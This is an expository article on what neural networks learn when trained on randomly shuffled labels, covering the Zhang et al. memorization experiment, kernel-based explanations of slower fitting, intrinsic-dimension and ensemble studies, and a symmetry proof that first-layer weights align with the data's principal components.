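# What neural networks learn when trained on randomly shuffled labels

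## What does shuffling the labels remove, and what does it leave?

To train a neural network on random labels, researchers take a set of labelled examples, usually photographs, and replace the labels with ones unrelated to the pictures. One photograph of a dog may be labelled "airplane" and the next "frog". Because no rule connects the images to the labels any more, nothing the network learns about the labels can help it with a new photograph. Large networks still reach near-perfect accuracy on their training images. The experiment became famous as a test of theories about why neural networks work on new data. Later researchers examined the trained networks to find out what the weights encoded besides the arbitrary labels.

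### Classifiers and how they train

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Most of the evidence on random labels comes from small image classifiers, and much of it from one dataset, CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and ships. The training set has 50,000 images, exactly 5,000 per class, and the test set has 10,000. Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

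A neural network turns such a list into a label in stages, called layers. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In symbols, neuron k outputs g(⟨w_k, x⟩ + b_k), where x is the input, w_k the neuron's weights, b_k the constant and g the function. Usually g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the whole input. In a convolutional layer, the weights form a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, which the network applies at every position in the image, so the filter's effective inputs are small patches.

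The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Cross-entropy loss is the standard measure of how wrong these probabilities are. For a single example, it is −log of the probability that the network gives to the label in the training set. The loss is 0 if the network gives that label a probability of 1, and log 10, about 2.3, if it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes.

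Stochastic gradient descent lowers this loss. The weights start at random values, called the initialization. The algorithm picks a small random batch of training examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss on that batch, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats with another batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a run may take dozens of epochs. Training accuracy is the share of training examples for which the trained network returns the listed label. Test accuracy is the same share on images not used in training. A network generalizes when the two accuracies are close.

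### Covariance and principal components

Some of what a network learns from its inputs is visible only in the statistics of many weights at once, which take a little linear algebra to describe. If each image had just two neighbouring pixels, it could be plotted as a point on a graph, with the left pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the right pixel's on the vertical. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similarly bright, so the points would form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal.

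The variance of each pixel measures how widely the cloud spreads along that pixel's axis. The covariance is positive if the two brightnesses tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if they have no linear relation. The covariance matrix is the table of these variances and covariances. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.9. The cloud then spreads most along the diagonal, with a variance of 1.9, and least at right angles to it, with a variance of 0.1. These two directions are the principal components of the data. The first corresponds to overall brightness and the second to the contrast between the two pixels.

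The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, the directions v for which Σv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. When two eigenvalues are equal, the data has the same variance in every direction in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors, so any two perpendicular directions in that plane can be chosen as the components. Only the plane, called the eigenspace, is then uniquely determined.

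The same ideas apply in higher dimensions. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours is a point in a space of 27 dimensions. A filter applied to such patches has 27 weights, so it is a point in the same space. A large set of filters therefore forms a cloud with its own covariance matrix and principal components, and we can compare its shape with that of the cloud of data.

### The intervention

Researchers can randomize a training set's labels by shuffling the existing labels among the images or by drawing a new label at random for each image. Shuffling CIFAR-10's labels keeps exactly 5,000 of each class, while drawing new ones gives class counts that typically differ from 5,000 by 60 or 70. Either way, about one image in ten ends up with its true label by chance.

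Statisticians used shuffling long before deep learning. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) studies a test, common in computational biology, that compares a classifier's performance on real and permuted labels. If the classifier does no better on the real labels, it has found no genuine class structure. Work on neural networks more often draws new random labels instead of shuffling the existing ones. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) draws images and labels independently, and in some runs uses a different number of classes from the real data.

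Both procedures make the label statistically independent of the input, so p(y | x) = p(y). Before the intervention, a clear photograph x of a ship has p(ship | x) close to 1. Afterwards, p(ship | x) is 1/10 for every photograph. Shuffled labels depend slightly on one another, because anyone who knows 49,999 of them can work out the last, but they do not depend on the images. Independence is a property of the procedure, so any one draw can still contain chance correlations between images and labels. For example, the images labelled "frog" may happen to be slightly bluer than the rest. A network can use this correlation to lower its training loss, but the correlation will not recur in new images.

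Experimenters also vary the recipe in two other ways that greatly affect the results. The first is whether the labels stay fixed. Normally, each image keeps its random label for the whole run, so the network sees the same pairing in every epoch and can memorize it. Memorization here means fitting examples whose labels can't be predicted from patterns shared with other examples. If the experimenter draws new labels every epoch, no pairing lasts long enough to memorize, and the best the network can do is give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, which gives a loss of about 2.3.

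The second is how many labels to corrupt. A common scheme replaces each label, with probability p, by a class drawn uniformly at random. At p = 0.5, about 55% of the labels are still correct because some replacements are right by chance, so the images still partly predict the labels. The relation between images and labels disappears only at p = 1.

Shuffling the labels leaves the images unchanged. Cats still resemble other cats, skies are still smooth and mostly at the top, and neighbouring pixels are still alike. The architecture, the distribution of initial weights, and the optimizer and its settings also stay the same. The weights take a different path during training, because every update depends on the labels through the loss. But any regularity that recurs in networks trained on many different random labellings cannot have come from the labels.

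A companion experiment also removes the structure of the images by replacing them with random pixels, whose values are drawn independently, usually from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the real images. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Devansh Arpit and colleagues call the two conditions randY (noisy labels) and randX (noisy inputs), and define memorization as the behaviour of networks trained on noise. This definition is convenient for experiments, but it counts everything such a network learns as memorization, including anything it learns about the images alone.

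### The founding experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the experiment its standard form. They took networks known to do well on true labels and retrained them on random ones without changing the learning rate or other settings. On CIFAR-10 they used small versions of two well-known convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. For the runs on random labels they switched off the usual measures against overfitting, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and randomly cropped copies of the images. The results below are accuracies in percent, and the last column is for training on true labels with the same measures off.

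| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 10.12 | 82.00 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
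| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

Every network fitted all or nearly all of the 50,000 arbitrary labels but scored about 10% on the test images, no better than guessing. The training loss took longer to start falling than with true labels, but then it fell quickly, and training took longer overall by only a small constant factor. When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as more labels were corrupted.

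Zhang and colleagues also trained on random pixels, though only on CIFAR-10. (They call this condition "Gaussian" and use "random pixels" for photographs whose pixels they shuffled differently for each image.) The convolutional network also reached zero training error on these images, and it began to converge sooner than on real photographs with random labels. They suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of similar things, which makes arbitrary labels easier to fit.

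ImageNet is a far larger test, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, about the 0.1% expected from guessing. With true labels and the same settings, it reached 99.53% and 59.80%. Weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, did little to stop the network from fitting random labels. With both on, its training accuracy was still 91.18%. Among the smaller networks, the one exception was AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

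### What it showed about capacity

The result mattered because the leading explanations of generalization rested on capacity, roughly the range of labellings that a class of models can fit. In statistical learning theory, if capacity is small compared with the number of examples, training error is provably close to true error for every model in the class, including the one training picks. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is defined by a procedure almost the same as the experiment. Each of n examples gets a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, the model h in the class is chosen to maximize (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ), and that maximum is averaged over many rounds of tosses. The average is near 0 for a class too rigid to fit noise and 1 for a class that can match any sequence of tosses, and at 1 the resulting bound on the true error is too weak to be useful. Zhang and colleagues concluded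 that the Rademacher complexity of their networks must be close to 1.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the data rule out the possibility that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions the architecture can express. If the reachable subset were simple, training error would have to stay close to true error. With random labels on ten classes, the true error is 90%, yet the training error was zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the theorems still hold. Their premises fail for these networks, and a model can generalize well without a theorem that guarantees it.

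How much theory had to go is still in dispute. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older bounds of another kind pass the test. They score the particular network that training produced, and ignore the size of the class. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n],

where P(h) is a weight that one assigns to each possible model h before looking at the data, with more weight for models that compress into a short file. For networks trained on true labels the bound can be informative, and Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10. For random labels a short count shows that it cannot be. There are 10ⁿ ways to label n images with ten classes, so weights fixed in advance can give a model that fits a typical labelling no more than about 10⁻ⁿ. The square root is then at least √(log 10 /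 2), or 1.07, and a bound above 1 excludes nothing. Wilson adds that a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of a much older kind, also fits partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels without error and still generalizes reasonably.

Wilson's case is convincing as far as the bounds go. Once training has found a compressible network, the bound can guarantee how well it generalizes, but it doesn't explain why larger networks favour compressible solutions, which Wilson calls "a fascinating open question". The 2016 experiment does rule out any account of generalization based only on the architecture and the training algorithm, because both are identical in the run that generalizes and the run that does not.

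### Two questions

A neural network can fit random labels if it is large enough for the number of examples. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n points in d dimensions, and their experiments showed that ordinary training finds such solutions. A decade later, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 separately initialized convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with fixed random labels and another 20 on random pixels. As before, the networks fitted their training sets almost completely, and those trained on random labels had test accuracy near chance.

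A test accuracy of 10% means that the network's outputs carry no usable information about the true classes. It doesn't measure what the earlier layers have learned about the photographs, and Maennel and colleagues found that the first layer does pick up statistics of its inputs.

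## How does a network fit labels that follow no pattern?

A gradient step that corrects a network's output for one photograph also changes its outputs for others, usually most for similar ones. When similar photographs share a label, one correction therefore improves many outputs at once. With random labels, a correction often makes the outputs for similar photographs worse, so the network can fit the labels only by using finer differences between the photographs. This takes more training steps, and kernel-based theory gives an estimate of how many.

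### Why random labels take longer

Take the simplest case, with labels of +1 or −1 and a squared-error loss. Let y be the list of the n training labels and u the list of the network's current outputs on the n images. A small gradient step of size η changes the output on image i by about

η Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ (yⱼ − uⱼ).

Hᵢⱼ measures how much a correction for image j also changes the output for image i. To calculate it, one takes the derivatives of the two images' outputs with respect to each weight, multiplies them together, and adds up the products over all the weights. The function that gives this number for any pair of images is called the network's tangent kernel.

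Suppose there are only two images, and they are so alike that H₁₂ = 0.9 while H₁₁ = H₂₂ = 1. The matrix is the same as in the two-pixel example above, so its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. If both images have the label +1, the labels lie along the first eigenvector, and the error shrinks as exp(−1.9t), where t is the step size times the number of steps. If one label is +1 and the other is −1, the labels lie along the second eigenvector, and the error shrinks as exp(−0.1t), which is 19 times slower.

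The same holds for n images. Along an eigenvector vᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ, the remaining error is proportional to exp(−λᵢt), and the squared error to exp(−2λᵢt). *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved that gradient descent closely follows this decay in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, if that layer is wide enough and the initial weights are small enough. The proof assumes that only the first layer's weights are trained. The speed of training therefore depends on how much of the labels' energy, (vᵢ·y)², lies along each eigenvector.

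In one example, three eigenvectors have eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1, and training stops at t = 4.6. One set of labels has 90%, 9% and 1% of its energy along the three eigenvectors, and the other has a third along each.

| Eigenvalue | Share of squared error left along it | Labels split 90/9/1 | Labels split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | practically 0 | 90% → 0% | 33.3% → 0% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9% → 0.001% | 33.3% → 0.003% |
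| 0.1 | 39.9% | 1% → 0.4% | 33.3% → 13.3% |
| Total error left | | 0.4% | 13.3% |

The evenly split labels reach 0.4% only at t = 22, almost five times as late.

Random labels are spread roughly evenly across the eigenvectors because the eigenvectors depend only on the images. If each label in the vector y is +1 or −1 by coin toss, the expected value of (v·y)² is the sum of the squared entries of v, which is 1 for every unit-length eigenvector v. True labels align more with the top eigenvectors, because those eigenvectors take similar values on similar images, and similar images usually belong to the same class.

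Arora and colleagues checked this on pairs of classes from CIFAR and from MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. The eigenvalues fell off steeply. True labels had most of their energy along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels had nearly equal amounts along all of them. Some labels are even harder to fit than random ones. When Arora and colleagues used the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the labels, training was extremely slow, as the theory predicts.

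The eigenvalues also determine how far the weights must move. To leading order, the squared distance from the initialization to the solution is yᵀH⁻¹y, or Σ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ. In the example, this sum is 0.28 for the uneven split and 3.7 for the even one (taking the total energy as 1), so the weights move about 3.6 times as far to fit the evenly split labels. Arora and colleagues used the same quantity to bound test error by √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n), which one can calculate before training. Unlike the capacity measures that failed in the 2016 experiment, this bound depends on the labels, and on both datasets it rose roughly in step with the actual test error as they randomized more of the labels.

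### Where the fixed kernel fails

All of this assumes that H stays constant during training. The theorem guarantees this only for hidden layers whose width grows at least as fast as n⁷. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n⁷ is about 8 × 10³², while the fully connected networks of Zhang and colleagues had 512 units per layer. H may stay nearly constant at much smaller widths than the theorem requires. However, *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) and *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) both point out that a constant kernel means the features in the hidden layers do not change. The theory therefore leaves out anything the hidden layers might learn from the images.

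In practical networks the kernel changes a great deal. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020) tracked the tangent kernel of VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, during training on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of the labels randomized. By the time the network fitted the whole training set, the kernel's largest and average eigenvalues had each grown more than a hundredfold. The large eigenvalues grew faster than the small ones, so the kernel became concentrated in fewer directions. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, fell below 10% of its initial value with true labels and below 20% with half the labels randomized.

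The kernel also became more aligned with the labels. In runs with many random labels, while test accuracy was still rising, the kernel matched the true labels of test images much better than the mostly random labels of training images. Once the network began to overfit, the effective rank rose again. According to *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, a kernel that aligns with the labels speeds up training, so the advantage of true labels may be larger than we would estimate from the kernel at initialization.

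The shape of the training curve is further evidence against a fixed kernel. With a fixed kernel and either squared error or cross-entropy, small gradient steps reduce the loss fastest at the beginning and ever more slowly afterwards. With random labels, the loss often plateaus and then falls steeply, as Zhang and colleagues noticed. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, call the plateau the "hunting stage". They saw it in three convolutional networks trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10, but not when the same networks were trained on true labels.

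Gu and Tresp's explanation is that gradients partly cancel at first, because similar images with different labels pull the same weights in opposite directions. After several epochs, the network gives images with the same label similar hidden activations, even if the images look nothing alike. The gradients then point in similar directions, and training speeds up. The evidence is indirect, since Gu and Tresp measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and used it as a proxy for the weight gradients. But the explanation is consistent with the plateau, and it requires the hidden layers to change during training.

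### What differs between real and random data

The kernel theory implies that a network learns patterns common to many images first and details of single images last. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* reports the same order in ordinary networks. When Arpit and colleagues randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy on validation images with correct labels peaked before training accuracy was high. Validation accuracy then fell as the network fitted the remaining, arbitrary labels.

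Arpit and colleagues also tested whether some examples are easier than others. They trained a fully connected network for a single epoch from 100 different initializations and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. On random pixels, the error rates varied no more than chance would produce, so all the examples were equally hard. On real images with random labels, the error rates varied less than with true labels but more than chance would produce. They take this as a sign that the network uses some shared patterns even when the labels are random. For instance, an image may be easy if the images most like it happen to have the same random label.

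A second measure, loss sensitivity, captures how strongly a training example affects later training. It is the gradient of the loss after t updates with respect to the pixels of an example used earlier, averaged over t. In a tiny network trained on 1,000 shrunken digits, only some of the real images had a high sensitivity, while nearly all of the random ones did. The contrast persisted when every example had its own class. Real and random images thus lead to different training even when the labels give no reason to group them.

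A network learns a more complex function from noise than from real data. Arpit and colleagues measured the proportion of validation images whose predicted class they could change by altering each pixel imperceptibly. This proportion was higher after training on random labels or random pixels than after ordinary training, and it grew as training went on. The boundaries between predicted classes therefore pass close to more images when a network is trained on noise.

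Arpit and colleagues found that some regularizers slow memorization much more than they slow ordinary learning. Dropout did this best, and at suitable rates it greatly reduced training accuracy on random labels while hardly affecting validation accuracy on real ones. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that regularizers at their usual settings don't prevent a network from fitting random labels, because Arpit and colleagues tried a wide range of strengths.

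### Are the examples stored separately?

A lookup table stores each image and its label in a separate entry. Doubling the number of entries doubles the space the table needs, and storing one entry doesn't make it easier to store another. If a network memorized random labels this way, the number of weights it needed per label and the number of times it had to see each image would stay the same as the number of images grew.

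In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) measured how many dimensions training needs to fit a set of labels. They drew d random directions in the space of all a network's weights and let training move the weights from their random initialization only along those directions. They then increased d until the network reached a set accuracy. For true labels, the threshold was 90% of the best validation accuracy, and a fully connected network on MNIST needed about 750 dimensions. For shuffled labels, they required 90% training accuracy instead, and a network with 959,610 weights needed 190,000 dimensions to memorize 50,000 labels, or 3.8 per label. With half the training set it needed 130,000 dimensions, or 5.2 per label, and with a tenth of it 90,000, or 18 per label.

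Li and colleagues suggest that a network memorizing a large set uses "shared machinery for memorization", but add that the best interpretation is not yet clear. The three measurements fit a simple formula of about 80,000 dimensions plus 2.2 for each label, which gives 91,000, 135,000 and 190,000. On this reading, the number of dimensions needed for one more label hardly changes as the dataset grows. The average per label falls because more labels share the fixed 80,000.

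These counts are only rough measures of storage. A label with ten possible values carries 3.3 bits of information, while 3.8 numbers of 32 bits each could hold about 120 bits. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the measure exactly, as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. If the solutions form a flat surface, d is the number of independent constraints they satisfy. For other shapes, d also depends on their geometry, and a bounded set of solutions requires the full dimension however simple the task is. Some of the 80,000 dimensions may therefore reflect the shape of the solution set, or the difficulty of finding a solution by gradient descent within a random plane.

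Attri and Guth measured the time. They trained convolutional networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the number of epochs until training accuracy reached 95%. This is also the number of presentations per image. It fell as the training set grew, and it followed the formula

epochs to 95% = a + b/n,

where n is the number of training images. With a batch size of 108 and a learning rate of 0.01, b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for true labels, random labels and random pixels alike. The other constant, a, is the number of presentations that an image would need in an infinitely large training set, and it differed widely. The table also shows how the network width needed to fit the training set grows with n, as the slope of log width against log n. In the last column, the batch size and the learning rate grow in proportion to the training set.

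| Training data | a, in epochs | Slope, fixed batch size | Slope, batch size growing with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 0.4 | 0.35–0.48 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.54–0.93 |

For random labels, the formula gives about 59 epochs with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000. Features that photographs share, such as edges and textures, cannot explain the drop, because it also occurs with random pixels.

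One epoch contains n/108 updates, so b/n epochs are b/108 updates, or about 700, whatever the size of the training set. The formula therefore describes a start-up period of about 700 updates, followed by a fixed number of presentations per image. In a large training set, the start-up period ends before any one image has been presented very often. Attri and Guth describe this as a positive interaction between examples, since updates made for unrelated images reduce the number of presentations that an image needs. But training on true labels has the same start-up period, so it probably isn't specific to memorization.

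No one knows what happens in those 700 updates. Their similarity to the fixed overhead in Li and colleagues' measurements suggests a connection, though Li's networks were fully connected and trained on digits. If these early updates leave something reusable in the weights, a network that has memorized one set of random labels should memorize a second set faster, and Maennel and colleagues found that it often does.

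The slopes in the table come from networks between a sixteenth and eight times the base width. A slope of 0.4 means that a network needs to be about 1.3 times as wide to fit twice as many random labels. The number of weights in most layers grows with the square of the width, so a network that needed a constant number of weights per label would have a slope of 0.5. The measured slopes are slightly below 0.5 for random labels and at or above 0.5 for random pixels. However, Attri and Guth stopped every run after 100 epochs, so a network that could have fit the data with more training counts as too small.

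With larger batches, the networks still needed fewer epochs to memorize random labels as the training set grew, though slightly more than with the fixed batch size. For random pixels, most of the benefit disappeared. With a quarter of the dataset or more, the networks never memorized all the random-pixel images within 100 epochs. Attri and Guth conclude that larger batches can weaken or reverse the positive interaction. Their experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of learning rate, because both rose together, up to sixteenfold, and some training runs on random pixels were unstable. Attri and Guth also ran each combination of settings only once, and they offer the formula as a description of their measurements, not as a general law.

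Gradient alignment was proposed as one mechanism to test, and Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) had already devised a suitable measure in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. For m examples with gradients gᵢ, the measure is m times the squared length of the average gradient, divided by the average squared length of the individual gradients. It gives the number of examples that a gradient step on one example helps on average, counting that example itself. It equals 1 if all the gradients are at right angles, so that the network fits each example independently, and m if they are identical.

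Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet. Across 50,000 real photographs, the measure peaked at about 40 and stayed near 20 while the loss was falling. It was much lower when they replaced the photographs with noise. But in AlexNet, an older network, it became surprisingly high on noise images late in training. It stayed close to 1 in the first few layers, as expected if the network fitted each image independently, but in the final, fully connected layers it was about as high as on real photographs. Chatterjee and Zielinski treat this as a weakness of averaging over a whole network. The result also shows that a training step that fits one noise image can help fit others in the upper layers, perhaps because all images with the same label raise the same output. Whether this explains the start-up delay remains untested.

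In an older experiment on MNIST, by contrast, Arpit and colleagues found that the number of epochs needed to reach 100% training accuracy rose with the size of the training set, and rose more steeply when they replaced more of the images with noise. Their network was fully connected, and they trained until it fit every example, which may take far longer than fitting the first 95%. A network close to the limit of what it can store would also slow down as the dataset grew. The measured time also depends on how training accuracy is computed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures how long transformers, the networks behind language models, take to memorize random labels. The measured times were two to fourteen times shorter when accuracy came from a separate test after each epoch than when it came from the training batches, where dropout was switched on.

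### Do two networks learn the same function?

Two networks that have memorized the same random labels agree on every training image, but whether they agree on new images depends on how they memorized. They would agree if each gave a new image the label of the most similar training image and both judged similarity in the same way. The fixed-kernel theory also predicts agreement, because in its limit of very wide layers and very small initial weights, the output on a new image x does not depend on the particular initial weights. That output is Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(H⁻¹y)ᵢ, where k is the kernel.

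Attri and Guth used ensembles of 20 networks that differed only in their initial weights, and their results contradict both predictions. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two networks are certain of the same class, the divergence is 0. If one is certain of "cat" and the other of "frog", the average prediction is split evenly between the two classes, and the divergence is log 2.

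Networks trained on random labels disagreed increasingly about the training images for a while, then came to agree almost perfectly. On test images, they grew more confident as training continued but also disagreed more. Over many initializations, they predicted each class about equally often for a given test image. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either the training or the test images.

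Networks trained on random pixels disagreed on new noise images about as much as if each had picked a class at random with the same confidence. Networks trained on random labels disagreed on new photographs slightly less than such random choices would. The images may still have some common influence on these networks, but differences in confidence between the networks could also lower the disagreement score. Attri and Guth do not treat the comparison as a test of independence.

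Gu and Tresp had reached a similar result with a different method, which they summarized as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". They used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 to find pictures that one network assigned strongly to a given class, then showed these pictures to a second network. Networks trained on true labels gave nearly the same outputs even when their architectures differed, while those trained on random labels gave very different outputs even when only the random seed differed. Neither weight decay nor data augmentation changed the result for random labels. This disagreement is more informative than the agreement under true labels, because it occurred even though all the networks had fitted the same 50,000 random labels, whereas any accurate classifier should recognize a typical ship.

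Neither experiment shows what happens inside the networks. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and five with a single shared set of random labels, then compared the networks layer by layer. They used canonical correlation analysis to look for weighted sums of neuron activations in one network that rise and fall together with weighted sums in another.

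In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more alike than those trained on random labels. Two networks that had memorized the same random labels were as different from each other as either was from a network trained on true labels. Their outputs matched on training images but not on test images, as in the later ensembles.

In the early layers, all ten networks were about equally similar to one another, whichever labels they had trained on. Morcos and colleagues suggest that networks need the same low-level detectors, such as edge detectors, for any labelling. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because canonical correlation is unaffected by linear transformations. Before the ReLU, any two sets of first-layer filters that span the whole space of image patches count as identical, even if the filters are random and untrained. Testing whether training on random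 labels gives the first layer a structure of its own requires examining the weights directly.

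## Why do first-layer weights align with the principal components of the data?

Maennel and colleagues proved that, for idealized data, training on random labels can stretch or shrink the distribution of first-layer weight vectors only along the principal components of the data. Because the proof relies only on symmetry, it covers a wide range of networks, but it doesn't determine how much the distribution stretches in each direction.

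### The theorem

Let Σ_x be the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_w that of the first-layer weight vectors. Σ_w is aligned with Σ_x if every eigenspace of Σ_x lies inside an eigenspace of Σ_w. When each matrix has distinct eigenvalues, this means they have the same eigenvectors. Alignment is not symmetric. The identity matrix is aligned with every matrix, because every direction is an eigenvector of it, but only multiples of the identity are aligned with the identity.

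Proposition 1 of Maennel and colleagues makes these assumptions:

- The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ_x. In a convolutional layer, this must hold for the patches instead, which must not overlap and must be independent of one another.
- The initial first-layer weights come from a distribution that looks the same after any rotation, such as independent normal draws with equal variance.
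- The labels are independent of the inputs.

The proposition is that after any number of steps of stochastic gradient descent, a randomly chosen first-layer weight vector w has mean E[w] = 0 and covariance Σ_w = E[wwᵀ] aligned with Σ_x. This holds regardless of the number of classes, the later layers or the learning rate.

### The proof

The proof uses the rotations and reflections that leave the distribution of the data unchanged. These are the orthogonal matrices G for which GᵀΣ_xG = Σ_x.

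In the earlier two-pixel example, the data form an ellipse with its long axis on the diagonal. Reflecting the ellipse across either of its axes leaves it unchanged, but rotating it by 30 degrees does not. In d dimensions with distinct eigenvalues, 2ᵈ rotations and reflections leave the ellipsoid unchanged, and each flips the signs of a subset of the principal components. If two eigenvalues are equal, every rotation within the plane of their eigenvectors also leaves it unchanged.

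The first layer uses an input x only through its inner products with the weight vectors, and ⟨Gw, Gx⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩. The later layers therefore receive the same values when the input is Gx and the first-layer weights are Gw as when the input is x and the weights are w, so the output and the loss are also the same.

The gradients match as well. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight vector of neuron k is

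∇ₖ = Σⱼ δₖⱼ xⱼ,

where δₖⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the sum that neuron k computes for example j. Transforming weights and inputs together leaves these sums unchanged, so δₖⱼ stays the same, while xⱼ becomes Gxⱼ. The new gradient is therefore G∇ₖ. A step of size ε then gives

Gwₖ − εG∇ₖ = G(wₖ − ε∇ₖ),

which is what we would get by taking the original step first and transforming the result. The biases and the later weights receive identical updates in both networks. Since this holds at every step, a run that starts from transformed weights and inputs remains the mirror image of the original run to the end of training.

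Both runs are also equally likely. The initial weights w and Gw have the same distribution by assumption, and so do the inputs x and Gx. The labels do not depend on the inputs, so transforming the inputs does not change the probability of any labelling. The trained weights w and Gw therefore have the same distribution.

One of the transformations that leave the distribution of w unchanged is −I, so E[w] = −E[w] and the mean must be zero. Write cᵢ for the coordinate of w along the i-th principal component. Flipping the sign of cᵢ alone also leaves the distribution unchanged, but it turns E[cᵢcⱼ] into −E[cᵢcⱼ] for j ≠ i, so this covariance must be zero. The principal components of the data are therefore eigenvectors of Σ_w. If two of the data's eigenvalues are equal, a 90° rotation in the plane of their eigenvectors swaps the two coordinates, up to a sign, so the weights have the same variance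 along both.

With two pixels, reflecting the data across the diagonal swaps the left and right pixels. Σ_w must stay the same under this swap, so both weights have the same variance a, with some covariance b between them. For any a and b, the eigenvectors of such a matrix lie along the two diagonals, as they do for the data.

The proof needs random labels only to show that the two runs are equally likely. If the label instead depended on whether the left pixel is bright, swapping the pixels would make it depend on the right pixel, and the two runs would no longer be equally likely. The proof would still work if the labels depended on the input, as long as the transformed input Gx had the same label probabilities as x. Maennel and colleagues expect approximate alignment with true labels too, because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels carries little information about the class of the whole image.

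The normal distribution matters only for its symmetry, which real photographs don't have exactly. For example, when pixel values are centred on zero, the transformation −I turns a photograph into its negative, which is not equally likely to occur. Overlapping patches cause a different problem, because a pixel that belongs to two patches would have to change in two ways at once. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect approximate alignment for photographs, but not a guarantee.

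### What the theorem leaves open

The expectation in Σ_w is over random initial weights, training sets and labels, so the filters of any one network don't have to be exactly aligned, and no single filter has to resemble a principal component. Estimating Σ_w for networks of ordinary size takes several independent training runs.

Maennel and colleagues add that the argument also applies to a single run of an infinitely wide network, but width averages out only the randomness of the initial weights. The argument also requires the labelled training set to be unchanged by every transformation, which is only approximately true of a finite set. An extreme case is a linear network with one hidden layer and a single output, where the gradient for every hidden neuron is a multiple of the same vector, Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ, where rⱼ is the error on example j. At each step, all the weight vectors therefore move along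 the same line, however many neurons there are. That line depends on the particular random labels and is usually not a principal component. Averaging over many labellings restores the alignment.

A larger gap in the theorem is that the weights are already aligned before training, because their initial covariance is a multiple of the identity, which is aligned with every matrix. The conclusion would hold even if the learning rate were zero, so alignment alone is not evidence that the first layer has learned anything.

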